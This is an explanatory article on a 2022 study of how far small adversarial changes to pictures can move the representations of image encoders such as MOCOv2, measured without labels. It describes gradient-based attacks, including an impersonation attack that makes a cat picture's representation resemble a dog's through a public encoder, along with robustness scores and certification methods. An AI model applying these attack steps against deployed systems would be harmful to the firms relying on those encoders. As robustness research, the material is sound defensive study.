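# Measuring the robustness of representation encoders without labels: the 2022 study by Petrov and Kwiatkowska

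## The study and the problem it addresses

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a vector, a list of numbers that other programs can use in its place. In *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022) proposed attacks and scores that show how far a small change to the picture can move that vector. Their procedure needs no labels and no specific task for the encoder. Among the standard encoders they tested, the one that did best on some scores did worst on others. When they trained an encoder called MOCOv2 a little longer on attacked pictures, all of its label-free scores improved, but the accuracy of a simple classifier built on it fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

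The vector is called the picture's representation, or "embedding" in many papers. A downstream task is a job that another model does with the representation, such as telling cats from dogs. Here, an encoder is robust if it gives nearly the same representation to pictures that look the same to a person.

Aleksandar Petrov and Marta Kwiatkowska both worked at the University of Oxford, Petrov in Engineering Science and Kwiatkowska in Computer Science. Toyota Motor Europe supported Petrov, and the European Research Council supported Kwiatkowska through a project called FUN2MODEL. *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, an account of the project in CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, describes methods for proving that a network will behave correctly within stated limits. Most of the project pursues this kind of proof, which is stricter than the study's attack-based scores. An attack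 can only search for failures, and finding none does not prove that none exist, so Petrov and Kwiatkowska added some probabilistic guarantees to their scores.

### Training an encoder without labels

An encoder is a function $f$ that maps an input in $[0,1]^n$ to a representation. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, $n$ is 150,528, because each pixel has three colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The older way to get a useful $f$ was to have people label a very large number of pictures, train a network to predict the labels, and then remove its final layer. Self-supervised training replaces the labels with a task whose answers come from the data itself. The task matters only because a network has to produce informative representations to solve it.

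MOCOv2 learns by a puzzle of this kind, and the method goes by the name of contrastive learning. He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, introduced the original version, MoCo. The training program takes a picture and makes two altered copies, each with its own random crop, colour shift and possible mirror flip. The two copies form a positive pair. A copy of this picture and a copy of any other picture form a negative pair. Training then adjusts the encoder so that positive pairs get similar representations and negative pairs dissimilar ones, by making this loss small:

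$$\text{loss}(q) = \log\left(1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{(q \cdot n_j \, - \, q \cdot p)/\tau}\right)$$

Here $q$ is the representation of one copy, $p$ is the representation of its partner, and $n_1$ to $n_K$ are the representations of $K$ copies of other pictures, called negatives. The dot product measures similarity, and the constant $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. For example, with $\tau = 0.2$ and three negatives that each have similarity 0.1 to $q$, the loss is about 0.05 if the partner's similarity is 0.9. If the partner's similarity is also 0.1, the loss is about 1.39, the same as for random guessing among four candidates.

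A large supply of negatives helps, so MoCo keeps a queue of representations from recent batches. It computes them with a second, slowly changing copy of the encoder, so that old and new entries remain comparable. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Baselines with Momentum Contrastive Learning*, created MoCo v2 by adding blur to the alterations and a small extra network used only during training. They trained it on the 1.28 million training pictures of ImageNet, a standard research collection, and ignored the labels. To test how useful the encoder's outputs were, they froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on those outputs with labels. With an encoder trained for 200 passes through the data, the probe named the right class for 67.5% of test pictures, against 76.5% for a network of the same design trained with labels from the start.

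People reuse such encoders mostly for practical reasons. One 200-pass run of the original MoCo took He and colleagues about 53 hours on eight graphics processors, and a run on 940 million Instagram pictures took about six days on 64. MoCo's representations also transferred well, giving a better starting point than representations learned with labels in seven tasks of finding or outlining objects. Someone with a few thousand pictures and one processor is better off downloading an encoder than training one. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) describes building on public pre-trained encoders as common practice, and systems built this way inherit any weaknesses the encoder has.

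### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Researchers have known about this weakness since 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could change an image classifier's answer almost at will by altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. Many of these pictures also misled other networks, including networks trained on different data.

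Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple explanation of adversarial examples. A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If every input changes by a small amount $\epsilon$, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the total rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of inputs. Each input changes by only $\epsilon$, but the change in the total grows with $n$, which is large for images. With $n = 150{,}528$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the total rises by about $7{,}500m$.

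Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same method to work. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the classifier's loss, which is how the loss changes with each input value, and moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. Computing the loss requires the correct label. Petrov and Kwiatkowska remove this requirement by replacing the loss with a distance between representations.

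The change is calculated rather than random, and this matters a good deal. On handwritten digits, one of Goodfellow and colleagues' networks misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. Training it on digits with random noise of the same size only reduced this to 86.2%, while training a network of this kind on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%. The crops and colour shifts in MOCOv2's training are also random, so there is little reason to expect much protection from them.

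An attacker with no limit on the changes could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget $\epsilon$ and require $\|\hat{x} - x\|_\infty \leq \epsilon$, so no colour value in the altered picture $\hat{x}$ may differ from the original $x$ by more than $\epsilon$. Petrov and Kwiatkowska use budgets of 0.05 and 0.10, which are about 13 and 26 levels on the 0 to 255 scale of an ordinary 8-bit picture.

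Those are generous budgets. Goodfellow and colleagues changed how GoogLeNet, a well-known image classifier, classified a picture with a perturbation the size of the smallest step an 8-bit picture can record. Petrov and Kwiatkowska assume that the altered picture is visually indistinguishable from the original. That is doubtful at 26 grey levels, and in their appendix they describe the changes that fool standard encoders as looking like noise. But an altered picture can be a threat even if the change is visible, as long as a person would still call the cat in it a cat.

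### The impersonation attack

Suppose a firm downloads MOCOv2, leaves it unchanged, and trains a small classifier to label its representations "cat" or "dog". The firm keeps this classifier secret. An attacker who wants a cat to pass as a dog downloads the same encoder. Using its weights, the attacker can compute the representation of any picture and the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to move the representation in a given direction. Security researchers call this kind of access to a model's weights white-box access.

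The attacker picks a picture of a cat, $x$, and a picture of a dog, $t$, and computes $f(t)$. The attacker then makes a series of small changes to the cat picture, each chosen to bring its representation closer to $f(t)$, and after each one brings any pixel that exceeds the budget back within it. The final picture, $\hat{x}$, still shows a cat, but when the attacker submits it, the firm's system runs it through the encoder and passes the classifier a vector much like a dog's.

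Keeping the classifier $g$ secret does not help the firm much, because $g$ receives only the representation. If $f(\hat{x})$ equalled $f(t)$ exactly, then $g(f(\hat{x}))$ would equal $g(f(t))$ for every possible $g$. Real attacks only bring $f(\hat{x})$ closer to $f(t)$, so whether the answer changes depends on $g$'s decision boundary, which the attacker cannot see. Petrov and Kwiatkowska tried the attack on pairs of cats and dogs from a collection of 25,000 photographs, with a linear probe as the secret classifier. They chose only pictures that the probe had classified correctly, and did not use the probe to make the changes. Against MOCOv2, the attack succeeded in 34% of attempts after three steps and 76% after fifty.

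The scenario assumes that the attacker knows which encoder the firm uses and can submit a picture with exact pixel values. It also assumes that the firm has left the encoder unchanged. This last assumption is the most likely to fail, because many developers continue training a downloaded encoder on their own data, and the attacker's copy then no longer matches the firm's. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) gives the defender full control over this further training, and still describes these attacks as typically doing damage afterwards. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) applies the scenario to encoders for EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. It explains that further training may preserve part of the original representation structure, in which case a perturbation made with the public encoder can keep working against the private model.

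Petrov and Kwiatkowska write about public encoders throughout. Foundation models are similar in that many separate products depend on one large, general-purpose network. But most of the study's experiments use encoders built on ResNet-50, a convolutional network of moderate size, and a single linear layer represents the downstream system. Extending the findings to products built on today's foundation models is therefore an inference that needs separate evidence.

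### The case against labels

Petrov and Kwiatkowska object that putting a classifier on an encoder, attacking the input images and counting the wrong answers measures the encoder's robustness for only one task. A test that uses the labels "cat" and "dog", for example, would miss an attack that gives one tabby the representation of another. This attack wouldn't matter for sorting cats from dogs, but it would make a register of lost pets confuse the two tabbies. The people who publish an encoder cannot know which tasks it will be used for.

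They also object that labels are often incomplete or misleading, and measurements support this. ImageNet gives each picture one label, although many pictures show several things. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) took the pictures that a standard classifier had got wrong and asked five people about each whether the predicted class was relevant to the picture. When they counted a prediction as right if at least four of the five agreed, the error rate fell from 22.69% to 9.47%. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) documents that some labels are also plainly inaccurate, even for pictures of a single object. The problem persists with newer classifiers, and *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) attributes up to 60% of models' apparent errors to missing labels.

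Stock and Cisse's second experiment, in which they attacked the pictures first, bears most directly on robustness. One attack changed the classifier's answer for a picture labelled "jeep" to "ambulance", and the vehicle had a red cross on it. The classifier was wrong on 92.04% of attacked pictures according to the official labels, compared with 76.78% according to the human viewers. The labels therefore overstated the damage by about 15 points, though most of it was real.

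The remaining complaint is that labels can carry stereotypes. Birhane and Prabhu, in *Large image datasets* (2020), cite a finding that 1,593 of the 2,832 categories for people in the full ImageNet collection were potentially offensive. This is a good reason to be wary of such labels, but it is a weak argument about measuring robustness, because Petrov and Kwiatkowska do not show that offensive categories distort any robustness score. Testing without labels also does not make an encoder unbiased. One work they cite at this point, by Steed and Caliskan, is about human-like biases in encoders trained without supervision.

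Researchers had already been training encoders to resist attacks without using labels. Several groups, for instance, had altered images to maximise a contrastive loss and then trained on the altered images. But all the earlier work that Petrov and Kwiatkowska reviewed used a labelled classification task to evaluate the finished encoder. They name one exception from the same year, a method by Wang and Liu that needs no labels but focuses on encoders trained by contrastive learning.

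Robustness is harder to measure without labels. An attack on a classifier has clearly worked when the classifier's answer changes, but a representation has no right answer. Any attack will move the representation some distance, and that distance means little without something to compare it with, because encoders differ in the scale of their outputs, and a single encoder may place some kinds of pictures close together and others far apart.

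## How to attack an encoder and score the result without labels

To score an attack without labels, Petrov and Kwiatkowska compare how far it moves a picture's representation with how far apart the encoder places the representations of unaltered pictures. A tester needs the encoder's weights, a measure of distance between representations, and a reference set of unlabelled pictures. The tester first records the distances between the reference pictures' representations, then attacks a sample of the pictures and computes up to six scores.

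The study calls its distance measure a divergence, which is any function $d(r, r')$ that is never negative and equals zero only when the two representations are identical. Euclidean distance, which most of the study uses, is one example. Another is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions and can give a different value when their order is reversed. The choice of divergence can favour one encoder over another. For example, MOCOv2's training loss is based on cosine similarity, so Petrov and Kwiatkowska also report that measure.

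The score also depends on the reference set. Suppose a hospital tests an encoder that will only ever receive chest X-rays. A reference set of everyday photographs would probably make the encoder seem more robust than it is, because the representations of a beach and a bicycle are much further apart than those of two X-rays, so any movement caused by an attack looks small by comparison.

### From labelled to label-free attacks

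In symbols, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues is:

$$\hat{x} = \text{clip}\big(x + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x), y))\big)$$

Here $f$ is a classifier, $\mathcal{L}$ is its loss, $y$ is the correct label, $\alpha$ is the step size, and "clip" sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. A targeted version subtracts the step and replaces $y$ with the attacker's chosen class. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many such steps, recomputing the gradient each time, so it can follow a curved loss that a single step would overshoot.

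U-PGD, the study's main attack, is PGD with the divergence in place of the loss. It starts from a random point within the budget, $\hat{x}_0 = \text{clip}(x + u)$, where each entry of $u$ is a random number between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The untargeted attack then pushes the representation away from the original:

$$\hat{x}_{k+1} = \text{clip}\big(\Pi_{x,\epsilon}[\hat{x}_k + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_{\hat{x}_k} d(f(\hat{x}_k), f(x)))]\big)$$

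The targeted attack pulls it towards the representation of another picture $t$:

$$\hat{x}_{k+1} = \text{clip}\big(\Pi_{x,\epsilon}[\hat{x}_k - \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_{\hat{x}_k} d(f(\hat{x}_k), f(t)))]\big)$$

The projection $\Pi_{x,\epsilon}$ enforces the budget separately for each colour value. If the original value is 0.40, the budget is 0.05 and a step raises the value to 0.453, the projection lowers it to 0.45. The number of steps also limits how far a value can move. After $k$ steps of size $\alpha$, each value is at most $k\alpha$ from its random starting value, so a short attack with small steps can reach only part of the range the budget allows.

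The untargeted attack cannot start from $x$ itself. The distance from $f(x)$ to $f(x)$ is zero, the smallest value a divergence can take, so the gradient there is zero or, for Euclidean distance, undefined. Either way the attack has no direction to follow. U-PGD's random start solves this. The one-step version, U-FGSM, has no random start and uses a small offset $\eta$ instead:

$$\hat{x} = \text{clip}\big(x + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x d(f(x), f(x + \eta)))\big)$$

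An implementation of this formula should treat $f(x+\eta)$ as a constant when computing the gradient, because if both terms vary with $x$, their changes largely cancel. For a linear encoder, the gradient would then be exactly zero. Targeted U-FGSM needs no offset because $f(x)$ and $f(t)$ already differ.

### Earlier attacks as special cases

To cover the label-free attacks that other groups had built for training, Petrov and Kwiatkowska replace the divergence with any differentiable loss $\mathcal{L}(f, x, \hat{x}_k)$ and let the attack increase it:

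$$\hat{x}_{k+1} = \text{clip}\big(\Pi_{x,\epsilon}[\hat{x}_k + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_{\hat{x}_k} \mathcal{L}(f, x, \hat{x}_k))]\big)$$

Setting $\mathcal{L} = d(f(\hat{x}_k), f(x))$ gives untargeted U-PGD, and $\mathcal{L} = -d(f(\hat{x}_k), f(t))$ gives the targeted version.

With the KL divergence, the untargeted attack is the same one that Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues used to train classifiers in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019). Their "representation" is the classifier's list of class probabilities, and the attack searches for a small change to the picture that alters this list as much as possible. They had a good argument for leaving labels out, which is that a classifier's error rate under attack is at most its error rate on clean pictures plus the rate at which the attack changes its answer, and only the first requires labels. The second is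 often larger. One adversarially trained network they cite classified 87% of clean pictures correctly but only 46% of attacked ones, so its error rate was 13% on clean pictures and the attack added 41 points.

Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, used a contrastive loss like MoCo's. The attacked copy of a picture takes the place of $q$ in that loss, and the attack increases the loss, which moves the copy's representation away from its partner's and towards those of other pictures. Ho and Vasconcelos (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Examples*, attacked a whole batch at once, in a single step. In a contrastive loss each picture also serves as a negative for the others, so changing one picture affects every picture's loss. Their attack therefore maximises the total loss over the batch, $\bar{\mathcal{L}}(f, X)$, where $X$ is the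 list of pictures. They aimed to learn better representations and stated that robustness was not the goal.

The general form covers almost any attack that follows the sign of a gradient, so a programmer can write the attack once and swap the loss. This generality does not show that U-PGD finds changes as damaging as those the specialised attacks find. Petrov and Kwiatkowska did not compare them, on the grounds that the earlier methods used different models, data and objectives. Researchers have since designed attacks for particular architectures too. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025), for instance, presents a task-agnostic attack tailored to vision models that use attention.

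### Scores for untargeted attacks

Let $\hat{x}$ be the result of an untargeted attack on $x$. The universal quantile is the share of random pairs of clean pictures whose representations lie no further apart than the attack has moved $f(x)$:

$$q = \mathbb{P}_{x', x''}\big[d(f(x'), f(x'')) \leq d(f(\hat{x}), f(x))\big]$$

A quantile of 0.9 means the attack moved the representation at least as far as the two members of 90% of pairs are from each other, so lower is better. The score does not depend on the scale of an encoder's outputs, and with Euclidean distance the same is true of the other five scores.

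This quantile doesn't account for whether an attack moves a picture towards another one. Suppose an encoder places picture $x$ at $(0,0)$, picture $x'$ at $(4,0)$ and a third picture at $(4,2)$. The distances between them are 4, 2 and about 4.5. An attack that moves $x$ to $(3,0)$ and one that moves it to $(0,3)$ both move it by 3, which is more than one of the three distances, so both get a quantile of one third. But $(3,0)$ is only 1 away from $x'$, so a downstream model could easily confuse the two pictures, while $(0,3)$ is 5 away from $x'$ and still closest to the original position of $x$.

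Breakaway risk separates the two cases. It is the probability that the attacked picture's representation lies closer to a random other picture's than to its own original's:

$$\mathbb{P}_{x, x'}\big[d(f(\hat{x}), f(x')) < d(f(\hat{x}), f(x))\big]$$

The move to $(3,0)$ is a breakaway and the move to $(0,3)$ is not. The score also depends on local density, because a short move in a dense region of the representation space can take a picture past many neighbours. The universal quantile instead compares that move with distances across the whole reference set.

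Because the risk averages over all other pictures, it can be tiny even for a poor encoder. With 100,001 reference pictures, an attack that brings each picture closer to exactly one other than to its own original produces a breakaway risk of 0.001%. Petrov and Kwiatkowska therefore also report nearest neighbour accuracy, the fraction of attacked pictures for which no other clean picture is closer than the original:

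$$\frac{1}{|D'|}\sum_{x \in D'} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{no } x' \in D,\ x' \neq x,\ \text{has } d(f(x'), f(\hat{x})) < d(f(x), f(\hat{x}))\big]$$

Here $D$ is the reference set, and $D'$ is the sample of $D$ that the tester attacks. This accuracy is zero in the case just described.

Both scores have a weakness that comes from their definition. The untargeted attack maximizes the distance from $f(x)$, regardless of where the other pictures lie. If small changes to $x$ could move its representation to either $(3,0)$ or $(0,3.1)$, a perfect attack would produce $(0,3.1)$ because it is further away, and the tester would record no breakaway even though one was possible. So a low breakaway risk is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, and a stronger attack may not raise it.

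### Scores for targeted attacks

Write $\hat{x}^{\to x'}$ for the result of attacking $x$ towards $x'$. The relative quantile is the distance that remains after the attack, divided by the distance before it:

$$\frac{d(f(\hat{x}^{\to x'}), f(x'))}{d(f(x), f(x'))}$$

The relative quantile is a ratio, despite its name, and a higher value means a more robust encoder. A value of 1 means the attack achieved nothing, and 0 means the encoder can no longer tell the attacked picture from the target. In the plane, if an attack moves $x$ from $(0,0)$ to $(2.5, 0)$, its distance to the target falls from 4 to 1.5, so the relative quantile is 0.375.

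The encoder is in more serious trouble if both pictures can move. Suppose a second attack brings $x'$ from $(4,0)$ to $(1,0)$. The two representations have now passed each other, which suggests that some pair of small changes would give both pictures the same representation. Overlap risk is the probability of this for a random pair:

$$\mathbb{P}_{x, x'}\big[d(f(x), f(\hat{x}'^{\to x})) < d(f(x), f(\hat{x}^{\to x'}))\big]$$

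Both distances start from $f(x)$. Here they are 1 and 2.5, so overlap occurs. The adversarial margin measures its size by dividing the difference by the original distance between the pictures:

$$\frac{d(f(x), f(\hat{x}'^{\to x})) - d(f(x), f(\hat{x}^{\to x'}))}{d(f(x), f(x'))} = \frac{1 - 2.5}{4} = -0.375$$

A negative margin means overlap, and a larger positive one means more room between the two pictures.

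For any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, the margin is at most the sum of the two relative quantiles minus one. In the example, the quantiles are 0.375 and 0.25, and the margin equals this bound, $-0.375$, because all the points lie on one line. It follows that overlap is certain if each attack covers more than half of the distance to its target. The reverse does not hold. Suppose the attacks move $x$ sideways to $(2,3)$ and $x'$ to $(3,0)$. This counts as an overlap because 3 is less than 3.6, but the two representations are still 3.2 apart and have hardly approached each other. A space with hundreds of dimensions has many more ways to move sideways, so overlap risk is better read together with the relative quantile.

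### The self-similarity assumption

Petrov and Kwiatkowska count it as a mistake when an encoder places an attacked picture $\hat{x}$ closer to another picture $x'$ than to its original $x$, even if $x$ and $x'$ are nearly identical. Their main justification is what they call the self-similarity assumption. $\hat{x}$ should be more similar to $x$ than $x'$ is, because by definition a person cannot tell $\hat{x}$ from $x$. They also argue that nearly identical pairs are rare in a diverse collection, and that nobody can say which pictures count as similar without choosing a task.

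This works for two photographs of the same dog on different days. It is less convincing for consecutive video frames, which may differ by less than the budget, making $x'$ itself a permitted alteration of $x$. A tester whose reference set comes from video, or from a web crawl with many near-copies, would benefit from removing near-copies first. Exact duplicates never count as breakaways because the inequality is strict, but they make the adversarial margin undefined (zero divided by zero).

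Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, avoid the question by scoring each picture without reference to any others. They study ordinary edits such as JPEG compression and blurring, not attacks. Their score, DivergenceRadius, is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the representations of all the edited versions of a picture. They scale representations to length 1, so the radius runs from 0 to 1. Three representations spaced evenly around a circle get the worst possible value of 1, while a score based on the widest angle between two of them would give 0.75. However, the score doesn't compare the radius with the distances between different pictures, so an encoder that packs all its pictures into a small region would get a good score even if a little blurring turned one picture's representation into another's.

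### Gradient masking

All six of Petrov and Kwiatkowska's scores depend on the attack working. If the gradient is zero, U-PGD leaves the picture at its random starting point, the representation barely moves, and the encoder looks robust. Researchers use the term gradient masking when a network has no gradients useful to an attacker, even though damaging changes to the picture exist.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference that were meant to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on masked gradients, and better-designed attacks defeated six completely and the seventh partly. The causes of the masking included operations with no usable derivative, random changes to the input, and computations so deep that the gradient vanished or exploded. Masking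 can also arise by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in networks trained on voting data and traces them to the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

Athalye and colleagues list warning signs, most of which also apply to encoders without labels. An attack is suspect if one step does more damage than many, if a larger budget does not help it, or if random noise succeeds where the attack failed. Another check is to remove the budget. With $\epsilon = 1$, a targeted attack can turn the picture into the target, so a relative quantile that stays well above zero after many steps is a sign that the attack is failing.

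### Center smoothing

A robustness guarantee would not depend on the quality of any attack. Petrov and Kwiatkowska obtain one with a method that Kumar and Goldstein (2021) developed in *Center Smoothing* for networks that output something other than a class. The method replaces the encoder $f$ with a smoothed version $\bar{f}$. To compute $\bar{f}(x)$, one adds random Gaussian noise to each of many copies of $x$, runs them through $f$, and takes the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the representations. To move this centre far, an attacker has to move the representations of most of the noisy copies.

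The guarantee has the following form. For every $x'$ within Euclidean distance $\epsilon_1$ of $x$,

$$d(\bar{f}(x), \bar{f}(x')) \leq 2R$$

where $R$ is the radius of a ball around $\bar{f}(x)$ that still contains more than half of the noisy representations when $x'$ replaces $x$. The proof takes two lines. The smallest ball for $x'$ contains at least half of those same representations, so the two balls share at least one point. Neither has a radius above $R$, so by the triangle inequality their centres are at most $2R$ apart.

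Nobody can check every $x'$, but a known property of Gaussian noise lets a tester estimate $R$ from samples around $x$ alone. If $\epsilon_1$ equals the noise's standard deviation $\sigma$, a ball that contains about 84% of the noisy representations of $x$ will contain at least half of those of any permitted $x'$. Sampling adds a small correction, and Kumar and Goldstein's quick way of finding the centre raises the factor from 2 to 3. In their experiments the guarantee holds with 99% probability. Petrov and Kwiatkowska express the resulting radius as a universal quantile to compare encoders.

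The guarantee applies only to the smoothed encoder, not to MOCOv2 as it is ordinarily downloaded and used. It also covers much smaller changes than the attacks make. Changing each of 150,528 colour values by 0.05 gives a Euclidean distance of 19.4, but with the noise level and number of samples that Petrov and Kwiatkowska chose, the method cannot certify distances above about 0.6. An encoder could therefore have an excellent certified radius and still fail badly against U-PGD.

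### RVCL, a concurrent method

Wang and Liu (2022), in *Robustness Verification for Contrastive Learning*, offer a stricter guarantee, which applies to the original encoder and uses a budget on each pixel. Given two pictures $x$ and $x'$, their method, RVCL, looks for the largest budget at which every altered version of $x$ remains more similar to $x$ than to $x'$, by cosine similarity. They call this budget the robust radius.

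To find the robust radius, Wang and Liu add one linear layer to the encoder, with weights equal to $f(x)/\|f(x)\|_2 - f(x')/\|f(x')\|_2$. The layer's output is positive exactly when the altered picture is more similar to $x$ than to $x'$. This turns the problem into one about a two-way classifier, which existing verification programs can handle. Computing the exact radius is feasible only for small networks, so Wang and Liu use a program that computes a lower bound on the output over all permitted changes. They then search for the largest budget at which the bound is still positive. This budget, called the certified radius, is never larger than the robust radius.

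Breakaway risk involves much the same comparison, but for a single altered picture. The certified radius covers every change within the budget, including the breakaways that a distance-maximising attack misses. For one adversarially trained encoder and 500 small photographs, about 90% of the average certified radii lay between 0.044 and 0.093. Hard-to-recognise pictures tended to have smaller radii. Wang and Liu also argue that a classifier's robust radius can't exceed that of the encoder it is built on. If so, a small encoder radius means the classifier's radius is also small, but a large one doesn't guarantee that the classifier is robust.

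Wang and Liu's theory assumes the positive and negative samples used in contrastive learning, whereas Petrov and Kwiatkowska's scores work with any differentiable encoder. The robust radius itself seems to need only an encoder and cosine similarity, though, and the encoder's size may be the greater obstacle in practice. The verifier has to track bounds through every layer, and Wang and Liu tested it on small networks with handwritten digits and small photographs. U-PGD needs only gradients, which take little compute even for a large encoder.

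## Running the tests on standard and fine-tuned encoders

Petrov and Kwiatkowska scored nine encoders as released. They then fine-tuned two of them on attacked images, each in three ways, and scored the six resulting encoders.

Seven of the nine standard encoders are built on ResNet-50. One was trained with labels and serves as a comparison, with its final layer removed. The other six were trained without labels. MOCOv2, SimCLR and Nonsem use contrastive learning. Nonsem is a version of MoCo with extra negatives that have little recognisable content. AMDIM maximises the information that different views of a picture share, PixPro matches views pixel by pixel, and SimSiam matches views without negatives. The last two are transformers, which use attention instead of convolution. MAE learns by filling in hidden parts of a picture, and MOCOv3 is a successor to MOCOv2.

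The pictures came from PASS, a collection designed for training encoders without labels. Petrov and Kwiatkowska chose it because it is properly licensed and contains no people or identifiable information. The released version has 1,439,719 pictures, according to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine learning library. Because PASS has no people in it, the scores are weak evidence about encoders used on faces, and a firm that matches faces would need its own reference set.

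Petrov and Kwiatkowska computed the distances between all pairs of 10,000 PASS pictures (about 50 million) to get a scale for the quantiles. They then attacked the same 1,000 pictures on every encoder, using Euclidean distance, a step size of 0.001 and up to 50 steps, and reported the median quantile. For breakaway risk and nearest neighbour accuracy, they ran 25 steps with a budget of 0.05 and compared each attacked picture with the rest of PASS. For overlap risk and the adversarial margin, they attacked 1,000 pairs for 10 steps with the same budget.

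### No standard encoder does best on everything

The quantiles in this table are for a budget of 0.05. A higher relative quantile is better, and lower is better in the other columns.

| Encoder | Overlap risk | Breakaway risk | Relative quantile, 50 steps | Universal quantile, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with labels | 92.5% | 0.120% | 27.4% | 98.7% |
| PixPro | 39.6% | 0.190% | 37.6% | 14.4% |
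| AMDIM | 34.3% | 0.414% | 44.3% | 81.3% |
| SimCLR | 45.6% | 0.039% | 36.4% | 43.7% |
| SimSiam | 40.7% | 0.146% | 28.1% | 72.6% |
| Nonsem | 93.5% | 0.211% | 22.2% | 46.8% |
| MOCOv2 | 91.8% | 0.254% | 20.5% | 65.1% |
| MAE | 19.8% | 0.238% | 33.7% | 3.2% |
| MOCOv3 | 62.8% | 0.230% | 20.3% | 91.1% |

AMDIM has the lowest overlap risk of the ResNet-50 group and the highest breakaway risk of all nine encoders. SimCLR's breakaway risk is about a tenth of AMDIM's, but its overlap risk is 11 points higher. Some smaller gaps, such as the one between PixPro and SimSiam, could be due to chance, because with 1,000 pairs an overlap risk near 40% has a margin of error of about three points either way.

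The ranking also depends on the distance measure. After five targeted steps, AMDIM has the highest relative quantile in the ResNet-50 group when distance is Euclidean (80.8%). When distance is the largest difference in any single number of the representation, AMDIM has the lowest relative quantile on the same attacked pictures (62.0%) and SimCLR has the highest (89.4%).

Petrov and Kwiatkowska conclude that no standard encoder is the most robust, and the table supports them, but two of their more specific claims do not match their numbers. They write that MAE has the lowest breakaway risk of the standard encoders, but six of the other eight have a lower one. They also write that AMDIM has the worst nearest neighbour accuracy, but its 0.1% ties with SimCLR's for the best. The others score 0%, so the difference is one picture in a thousand and hardly matters.

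### Why overlap and breakaway disagree

Under Euclidean distance, the points closer to $f(x')$ than to $f(x)$ are those beyond the plane halfway between the two. An attack therefore causes a breakaway only if it moves the representation more than half of the way in the direction of $x'$:

$$\big(f(\hat{x}) - f(x)\big) \cdot \frac{f(x') - f(x)}{\|f(x') - f(x)\|_2} > \frac{1}{2}\,\|f(x') - f(x)\|_2$$

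A movement of any size at right angles to that direction, such as the move to $(0,3)$ in the earlier example, adds nothing to the left-hand side.

In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are usually close to perpendicular. A ResNet-50 representation has 2,048 numbers, so a movement in a random direction typically has only about 1/45 of its length along any given line. It would need to be around 23 times as long as the distance to $x'$ to cause a breakaway. Attacks don't move representations at random, so this is only a rough guide, but it helps explain how the standard encoders can have tiny breakaway risks even when their representations move very far. After 50 untargeted steps, every standard encoder has a universal quantile of 99.9%.

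Overlap risk is calculated from targeted attacks, which push one picture's representation towards another's. Judging by SimCLR's scores, it seems fairly easy to move representations towards one another, but the largest possible shift usually leads away from the others. With AMDIM, the largest shift more often ends among the representations of other pictures.

PASS has 1.44 million pictures, so even a small breakaway risk corresponds to many pictures. MOCOv2's risk of 0.254% means that an attacked picture has, on average, about 3,700 others closer to it than its own original, which fits MOCOv2's nearest neighbour accuracy of 0%. SimCLR's risk of 0.039% corresponds to about 560 pictures.

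With a reference set of 1,000, MOCOv2's breakaway risk would be about the same. But only two or three pictures on average would be closer than the original, so nearest neighbour accuracy might well rise above zero. Testers can therefore compare nearest neighbour accuracies only if the reference sets are the same size.

### The attacks stop too early

Fifty steps of 0.001 can move a colour value by at most 0.05 from its random starting point. With a budget of 0.10, that point lies anywhere from 0.10 below the original value to 0.10 above it, so moving from one limit to the other takes 200 steps. If the gradient always points the same way, only a quarter of the values can reach the limit in that direction within 50 steps, compared with half for a budget of 0.05.

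For all seven standard ResNet-50 encoders, the 50-step targeted attack got less close to its target with a budget of 0.10 than with 0.05. AMDIM's relative quantile, for example, was 47.3% at 0.10 and 44.3% at 0.05. Any change allowed at 0.05 is also allowed at 0.10, so the attack at 0.10 did not find the strongest change available. The likely reason is that the larger budget allows a larger random disturbance at the start, which 50 small steps cannot undo.

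According to Athalye and colleagues, one warning sign of gradient masking is that a larger budget does not strengthen the attack. Here the step size is the more likely cause, because the gradients were clearly useful. At the smaller budget, AMDIM's relative quantile fell from 80.8% after 5 steps to 70.3% after 10, 52.5% after 30 and 44.3% after 50, and it might have fallen further with more steps.

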